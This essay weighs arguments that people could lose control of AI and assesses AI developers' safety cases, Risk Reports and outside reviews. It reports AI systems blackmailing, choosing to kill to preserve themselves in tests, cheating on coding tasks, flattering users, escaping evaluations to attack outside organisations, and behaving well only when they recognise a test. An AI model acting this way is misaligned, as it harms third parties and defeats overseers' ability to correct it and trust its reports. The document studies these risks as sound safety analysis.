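Martin Randall disagreed about the symmetry. He argued that the theory that the sky is green and the theory that it is not green could each be proved wrong, but a theory that allows either colour could not. Evidence is less likely to refute a theory that is compatible with more outcomes.

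Both points hold in a simple numerical example. Suppose a test has ten possible outcomes. A bold theory gives one of them a probability of 90 per cent and divides the rest equally, while a cautious theory gives each outcome 10 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 9 to 1 for the bold theory if its favoured outcome occurs, and 9 to 1 for the cautious theory otherwise. The test can therefore count against either theory, as Kokotajlo says, but only the bold theory predicts a particular outcome, which is what Randall cares about.

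Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the outcome but cautious about the events leading up to it. Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the middle. Commenters gave the example of an atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict exactly when it will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour.

Barnett agreed that such cases exist but said they rest on strong evidence and well-supported theory. The atom example also supports him because the same theory gives the atom a 29 per cent chance of decaying in the first thirty seconds, and a physicist could check that figure with a thousand such atoms. A good theory of an eventual outcome usually gives at least some probabilities for what happens before it, so it is fair to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for theirs.

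### What the failures of 2025 and 2026 show

Barnett and colleagues reproduce the book's online list of six kinds of failure. In tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and several companies' models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic had invented. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. In public use, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and chatbots drove some people to delusion and suicide.

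In 2026 AI systems also broke into the computers of organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September OpenAI paused much of the work on its most capable models after an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access.

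These incidents are direct evidence that current systems sometimes overstep their developers' limits and that the barriers around them sometimes fail. They are only indirect evidence that people will permanently lose control. The agents in July appear to have been pursuing a test score rather than lasting power, they caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and people stopped them. OpenAI had also run the evaluation without some of its usual safeguards.

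Predicting a permanent loss of control from these incidents requires assuming both that the tendency to overstep limits will persist in far more capable systems and that those systems will get better at defeating barriers faster than people get better at building them. As with the plumber's records, more incidents of the same kind can't make up for doubts about these assumptions.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute bear more closely on the assumptions. In September 2026 the institute reported on simulated pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, run with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

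This could mean that more capable systems are more inclined to overstep their limits. But the figures count only completed attacks, so the newer model may have tried no more often and simply succeeded more often. That would still be dangerous, but it would be evidence about the model's abilities rather than its goals. Counting failed attempts too would help separate the two explanations.

### Alien drives or human faults?

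Yudkowsky and Soares think their six kinds of failure are what we should expect if AI systems have "alien drives". They compare training to evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but also gave us a taste for ice cream that nobody could easily have predicted. They argue that an AI's mature preferences will likewise be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

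Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They also reject the comparison with evolution, because evolution can select only genes, which don't contain what an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like an upbringing, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. answers that people brought up to disapprove of sex outside marriage still have it.

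The objection to the evolution comparison is a good one and undercuts the book's argument, but it doesn't show that developers will get the goals they want. S.K. attributes the behaviour of the flattering version of ChatGPT to training that favoured flattery, although flattery broke OpenAI's written rules for the model. If S.K. is right, the result of the training was predictable but still not what the company wanted.

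S.K. also gives better examples of alien behaviour than blackmail. One version of ChatGPT wrote obsessively about spirals and got users to post about them online. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after its developers told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well supported, though very few people would respond to that instruction by imitating Hitler.

But neither label rules out much. "Human-like" covers both kindness and genocide, while "alien" can cover anything the developers didn't intend. The attack on Hugging Face could be called human-like, because students often want to know how an examiner gives marks, or alien, because very few would break into another university to find out. Before the next round of tests, each side could make its label testable by listing some behaviour that it expects and the other side doesn't.

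Human-like faults in AI systems would be evidence against the claim that an AI's preferences are almost certain to differ from ours. They would weaken Carlsmith's argument much less, because it requires only that AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and people have often sought power at others' expense. As S.K. says, if AI systems had human drives, aligning them might be no easier than preventing Germans from endorsing Nazism. Barnett and colleagues think that anyone willing to accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to them. Whether that is reassuring depends on which humans the AI resembles and whether anyone could stop it.

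### The popular objections

Swoboda and colleagues examine three objections that are common in the media but rarely discussed in academic journals. The best known is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, such as misinformation and unfair treatment of some groups. Critics add that such talk attracts investment and lets technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

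Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this. Investment in AI that generates text and images rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, since work on one kind of risk can leave less money for another. But even if the critics were entirely right about distraction, a loss of control would be no less likely.

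Another objection is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as greed, carelessness and gullibility. On this view, we should deal with those failings, which we have good reason to do anyway, and need not spend much on studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several careful groups of researchers could create a danger together without any of them acting badly. Defenders of the objection can call the groups' failure to coordinate a human failing too. But if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the objection means only that someone should have prevented the harm. People may still have to study AI takeovers to find out which failings matter most.

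The third objection is that humanity would pass several checkpoints before a catastrophe and could stop at any of them. People could refuse to build a superintelligence, as the psychologist Steven Pinker advised in the case of a malevolent, tamperproof computer. They could also keep weapons away from a superintelligence, avoid automating the whole economy, or switch the machine off.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists would work. By definition it would plan and persuade better than people, so they expect it to find money and resources without our help. This reply needs more detail, because an AI could be better than any person at persuasion and still fail to persuade a guard who had orders not to talk to it. Supporters who answer every proposed safeguard by saying that a superintelligence would find a way around it should explain which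 abilities would defeat which safeguard.

There are checkpoints before that stage, but they only help if people use them, and Carlsmith's premise about incentives is a reason to worry that people won't. In 2026, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and, according to news reports in September, shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is evidence that a company can stop at a checkpoint, but weaker evidence that every company will, especially when stopping means losing to a competitor.

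### Will fixing each version be enough?

Barnett and colleagues have a rival theory that people can make AI safe the way they made cars and aircraft safer, by releasing a version, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and releasing a better one. As evidence, they say that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding problems and correcting them.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method will fail at the most important moment, because engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break between the two. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can still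 observe and correct problems.

Koçak and colleagues found much the same disagreement between two podcast guests, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from its failures.

Gradual progress doesn't settle this. Suppose AI goes through ten more generations, and the first has a 2 per cent chance of a failure that nobody can undo. The total risk depends on how that chance changes:

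| Risk in each new generation | Chance of at least one such failure in ten generations |
|---|---|
| Half the previous risk | 4% |
| The same | 18% |
| Half as much again | 96% |

Development is equally gradual in all three rows. Fixing each version leads to the top row only if people can see the failures, survive them and make repairs that still work in the next generation. Aircraft engineers can usually do all of this. AI developers may not be able to see the failures because, as S.K. says, the best current systems are probably aware when someone is testing them. A misaligned system too weak to win could behave well until it was stronger, and its good behaviour in the middle stage would give people false confidence.

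The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against such patience. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little to gain, and investigators could study what they had done. If misaligned systems usually reveal themselves early, developers have a better chance of correcting them. But these incidents provide evidence only about systems that people caught.

The claim that iteration will be enough is no more definite and no better warranted than the book it is meant to answer. Barnett and colleagues don't specify how low the risk has to be, by when, or what result would change their minds. Their theory is supported if a new model behaves well, and also if it misbehaves and its developers repair it. On this reading, only a failure that nobody could repair would count against the theory, and by then it would be too late. Their demand for predictions about earlier systems applies to their own theory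 as well.

Their evidence is good for present chatbots, which follow instructions much better than early models did. It is indirect for systems that can outwit their testers, and it depends on the assumption that the same methods will keep working. The recent record is also mixed, since some of the most serious incidents have involved the newest models.

To test both theories, an independent laboratory could give each new generation of agents the same tasks, permissions and safeguards, and count how often they try to do something forbidden. Supporters of iteration could predict that the rate will at least halve over the next three generations, and their opponents could predict that it won't. Because some agents may recognise the test, the laboratory should also check a random sample of their ordinary work. Anyone who expects the agents to start hiding their behaviour should say so beforehand,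 and say what signs the laboratory should look for.

### A profile of both theories

These are reasonable verdicts for late 2026, with separate columns for the two versions of the argument that people will lose control:

| | Loss of control: Carlsmith | Loss of control: Yudkowsky and Soares | Iteration will be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definiteness | Fair: a date, a damage threshold and a probability for each step, but "much harder" has no measure | Fair: an unmistakable outcome, but no date and no agreed test for superintelligence | Weak: no stated level of safety and no date |
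| Warrant | Fair: each premise can fail separately, but the last ones may fail too late to help | Weak: few observations before superintelligence would clearly count against it | Weak: both good behaviour and repaired failures count in its favour |
| Evidence | Fair: direct evidence of overstepping, only indirect evidence of lasting disempowerment | Weak: the same evidence, for a much more confident claim | Fair: a good record with chatbots, a mixed one with the newest agents |
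| Answers to objections | Fair: good replies to the popular objections, but a disputed choice of steps | Fair: a reply to most objections, but a doubtful comparison with evolution | Fair: a good reply about gradual progress, but none about systems that behave well only in tests |

The same evidence supports one version of the argument better than the other because that version claims less. A few years of AI systems breaking out of tests may be enough to take a 5 or 10 per cent risk seriously. It would take much stronger evidence to show that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence.

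## How mature is a safety case for a particular AI system?

A claim about one AI system in one setting is easier to test than a claim about all advanced AI. Engineers who build reactors, oil platforms and military aircraft have made similarly specific claims for decades, in documents called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

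After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators write a safety case for every installation. In a safety case, an operator has to explain why a pipe won't burst, instead of only showing that it meets the thickness required by a traditional rule.

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "Reactor 2 is safe enough to run at full power until its next inspection". Engineers break this into subclaims that are narrow enough to test. These might be that the operators can always stop the chain reaction, cool the fuel, and keep radioactive material inside the building. Evidence that they can always stop the chain reaction would include measurements of how fast the control rods drop.

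All four criteria for maturity apply to a safety case. The top claim is definite if it names the system, the setting and the acceptable level of risk. The case has a warrant if its authors explain, much as in Toulmin's model, why each piece of evidence bears on its subclaim, and also state what would make them withdraw the claim. The evidence can be direct or indirect. The standard objections come from people who know how similar systems have failed.

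### A small case for an imaginary model

Suppose a gas supplier wants an AI model called Heron to answer its customers' emails. Someone who smells gas should open the windows, leave the light switches alone and phone the emergency line, and bad advice could kill them. Heron's developer writes this safety case:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | When Heron answers this supplier's emails about gas leaks between January and June, at most one email in 100,000 will get a dangerous reply. |
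| Subclaim 1 | Heron drafts a dangerous reply to at most one such email in 1,000. |
| Evidence for 1 | Heron drafted none in a test with 3,000 emails. |
| Subclaim 2 | A filter stops at least 99 per cent of dangerous drafts. |
| Evidence for 2 | The filter stopped all 300 dangerous drafts that staff wrote to test it. |
| Condition for withdrawal | A dangerous reply reaches a customer. |
| Unanswered defeater | The developer built the filter from Heron, so it may miss the very mistakes that Heron makes. |

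If Heron made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 emails, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of handling 3,000 without one (0.999 to the power of 3,000). A higher error rate is therefore unlikely. The same reasoning gives a limit of one in 100 for the filter, and multiplying the two limits gives the top claim's figure of one in 100,000.

That multiplication is valid only if the filter catches Heron's own mistakes as reliably as it catches the ones staff invented. If it misses all of Heron's, the risk could be a hundred times higher than the developer claims. Another 3,000 emails of the same kind wouldn't answer this objection. The developer needs some real mistakes to try the filter on, and Heron made none in the test. The developer could get some by writing harder test emails, or could build the filter from a different model.

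The condition for withdrawal is a good one because a single dangerous reply would be strong evidence against the top claim. Suppose the supplier expects 10,000 of these emails in the six months. If the top claim is true, the chance that anyone gets a dangerous reply is just under 10 per cent. If Heron makes one mistake in 1,000 and the filter is useless, a dangerous reply is almost certain. But that reply could kill a customer, so the developer should also check a sample of Heron's drafts before they reach the filter.

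### Keeping a record of doubts

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a stricter way of writing safety cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They allow only five kinds of step in an argument, such as splitting a claim into parts or calculating one quantity from others. The developer must state and defend the conditions for each step. To multiply Heron's two figures, the developer would have to add a side claim that the filter is equally good at catching Heron's own mistakes. Reviewers could then see the weakest point in the argument without having to search for it.

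Bloomfield and Rushby also want the subclaims, wherever possible, to guarantee the claim above them. If the subclaims do, a reviewer who doubts the conclusion has to doubt some of the evidence or one of the side claims, and can't simply say that the argument seems weak.

People who have spent years on a system tend to look for reasons to think it is safe, so reviewers using this method search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how reviewers may write counterclaims or even a whole counter-case arguing that the system is dangerous. The safety case's authors then have to refute each doubt, change the system, or explain why the doubt is too small to matter. The doubts and replies stay in the document. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025),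 which tries the method on AI, the aim is to reach a point where "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision".

Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a way to calculate confidence in a case, but they warn that the absolute figures for higher-level claims mean little and are useful mainly for comparisons. This is because the figures depend on how closely the subclaims are linked, which hardly anyone knows. A top claim that needs twenty subclaims to be true, each with a probability of 95 per cent, has a probability of about 36 per cent if the subclaims are independent and 95 per cent if they are either all true or all false together.

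The method can record only doubts that someone has thought of. It also depends on reviewers who are willing to raise objections, and one of the best-known safety cases in Britain had no such reviewers.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) explains that the fire started when fuel leaked onto an exposed hot pipe.

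BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister whom the government asked to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

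The Nimrod safety case had nearly all the parts it needed, including a list of hazards and an outside adviser. But when BAE presented the work as complete, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports Haddon-Cave's findings that the company's project leader did not admit to large gaps in the analysis and that QinetiQ's manager on the project failed to give any real independent assurance.

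Almost everyone involved already believed that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades. The work on its safety case became a "documentary rather than analytical exercise", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The long record was weaker evidence than it seemed. A fleet with a one in forty chance of a fatal fire every year still has about a 47 per cent chance of flying for thirty years without one, so a fleet that never catches fire is only about twice as likely to produce such a record.

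The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. He wanted them to be shorter and written by the people who operate the aircraft instead of contractors. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", since anyone asked to write a safety case may assume from the start that the aircraft is safe.

### What AI developers claim

In October 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that companies building the most advanced models use safety cases to explain why those models are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI took up the idea on 29 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, after its agents had broken out of their test environments. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and that its guidelines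 cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

OpenAI's guidelines are fairly good on when to stop a training run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the case for a run, and each should be able to veto it. The run should pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge an urgent safety alert in time. But these procedures don't amount to a claim that a particular run is safe.

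People also disagree about what the top claim should be. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes Sean Heelan's complaint that OpenAI starts from the position that training must go ahead and promises only to keep incidents to a minimum. Heelan thinks the public expects OpenAI to guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's computers at all. That guarantee is much more definite than OpenAI's promise, since nobody has said how many incidents the minimum allows. Mowshowitz wants to count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would give an earlier warning, as would checking Heron's drafts before the filter.

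In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development or use. It also said that it now believes frontier training should take place without live internet access, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These measures support the narrow claim that a model in training cannot reach the internet, which one successful connection would refute. OpenAI does not seem to have published a full safety case for any model.

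Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a safety case. It covers several models, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and its part on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as hiding what they are doing. Another is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects everything it does and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four subclaims support this second claim, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour.

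A reader can challenge each of the four grounds separately, which is easier than arguing with a single verdict. But Anthropic calls the danger "unlikely" on two of them and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Whether together they justify "very unlikely" depends partly on whether all four assume that a badly misaligned model would have been detected by now. It also depends on what odds each phrase stands for, which Sherman Kent would have wanted stated.

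For most new models, Anthropic relies on a shorter argument in the system card it publishes with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues roughly that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new worrying properties. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 relied on a similar comparison with Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic rated alignment risk as "very low" but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. These ratings rank the models by risk but don't quantify it.

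Comparing a model with its predecessor is reasonable when the two are alike, but it gives only indirect evidence, and any mistake about the first model carries over to the next. It also works only if the new model's capabilities don't go beyond those of earlier models. Mowshowitz thought Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave Anthropic a clear lead at the top of the market. If he was right, comparing it with weaker models could not establish that its risk was very low. Anthropic would need new evidence about Opus 5.5 or a comparison with a model at least as capable.

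### When a model recognises the test

All these documents rely on tests of behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose a misaligned model sabotages one in every hundred tasks that it takes to be real, but never a task that it recognises as a test. A well-behaved model never sabotages anything. If testers set 1,000 tasks and find no sabotage, the value of that result depends on how many tests the model recognised:

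| Tests the misaligned model recognises | Chance that it passes all 1,000 | Likelihood ratio in favour of good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | About 23,000 |
| 90% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 |

In the last row, only ten tasks tested anything. The testers could set more, but if the model recognises every task written in a certain style, they would learn nothing from a million tasks in that style. A well-behaved model could also recognise tests, so recognition is only an undercutting defeater, which weakens the evidence that the model is safe without showing that it is unsafe.

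Nobody can properly measure the first column of the table. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 remarked more often than recent models that it might be in a test. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so counting these remarks gives only a minimum for how often models suspect a test. In the August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

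*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's reassurance in places "outruns the evidence it can actually give". A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The critic worries that the model may recognize when it is being tested, and also that Anthropic used very similar AI models to judge Opus 4.8's alignment. Similar models may overlook the same faults, which resembles the problem with Heron's filter. The critic does not conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

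One reply is that a model has to be quite capable to deceive its testers. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This was a sensible argument, but it gets weaker as models improve, so a company can't use it for long.

Watching models do ordinary work provides more direct evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built for long tasks, and saw failures that its tests before deployment had not captured. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring before restoring it. But failures in real work can do harm. Monitoring also works only if it detects them, and OpenAI has found that detection becomes harder as models become more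 capable.

### Who outside the company has checked?

METR has reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the part on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it cut nothing. Reviewers who have only the report can find a bad argument in it but not a danger it leaves out, and leaving out a danger was the more serious fault in the Nimrod's case.

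METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If a company and its reviewer can look at much the same data and disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, the threshold isn't definite enough.

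Anthropic had also changed this threshold and the one for biological and chemical weapons since its previous Risk Report. It may have had good reasons, but a company that revises a threshold should also publish the verdict under the old wording, so that outsiders can tell an improvement from an ad hoc change.

Readers can see less of the evidence than METR can. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that redactions make METR's wider study of the company's research harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team the kind of access an employee has, and that METR would publish its results.

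OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, is to test whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that it will examine:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
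4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

This is the basic structure of a good safety case, and outsiders are trying to find flaws in it. The third claim depends on the fourth, since a company that couldn't detect subversion would find none even if it had occurred.

The assessors have less freedom than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to promise in September, when he committed the company to "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on several grounds. Apollo can say when OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests. Transluce will see some safety case documents, but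 Mowshowitz notes that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. He adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

An assessor whose client sets the scope isn't bound to repeat QinetiQ's failure, and these four have better reputations to protect than most. But they can't answer an objection about something they weren't allowed to see. These seem fair verdicts on the documents so far:

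| | OpenAI's training guidelines | Anthropic's August Risk Report | Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definiteness | Weak: procedures, with no claim about a named model | Fair: numbered claims about named models, with verbal odds | Fair: a clear comparison, but "very low" has no agreed meaning |
| Warrant | Fair: vetoes and automatic pauses | Fair: separate claims, but a disputed threshold | Fair: a more capable model would break the argument |
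| Evidence | None yet: a method needs a case to test it | Fair: several lines, all weaker if models recognise tests | Weak: much of it comes from earlier models |
| Answers to objections | Fair: open about the difficulty, but the reviewers are insiders | Fair: lists its own limitations, with some outside review | Weak: a poor answer on recognition of tests |

### Is it too soon?

Some critics think safety cases are premature for AI. An aircraft engineer knows what a fuel pipe is for and how often such pipes leak, but AI developers don't design a model's behaviour part by part, and OpenAI admits that new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A safety case written under these conditions may give busy executives and ministers unjustified confidence.

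The list of dangers is a particular worry because a safety case can address only hazards that its authors have thought of, and a very capable system might find a route to harm that they missed. Mowshowitz doubts that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would produce an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced AI, although he thinks it would be far better than present practice. Anthropic's August report makes "threat modeling is sufficient" one of its eight claims. Stating that assumption is useful, but outsiders will find it the hardest claim to check.

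Defenders of safety cases reply that companies are going to train and release models anyway. A company that writes no safety case still relies on an argument that its model is safe enough, but nobody else can check that argument for mistakes. Safety cases can also start with claims that engineers know how to test, such as "this model can't reach the internet during training". Harder claims, such as "this model has good goals", may have to wait.

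This reply is convincing only if a safety case can come out against the company that writes it. Suppose a company would write a favourable case for 95 per cent of its safe models and 80 per cent of its dangerous ones. A favourable case would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so it should barely change a reader's view of whether the model is safe. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that OpenAI's tests can produce an unfavourable result. The model overstepped its limits and was more deceptive than its predecessor. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, though, and it is easier for a company to give up a model that users would have disliked.

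OpenAI's leaders have since gone further, proposing that every company show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set limit of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limit partly on perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limit, so a company that wants to pass it might be left to judge its own safety case.
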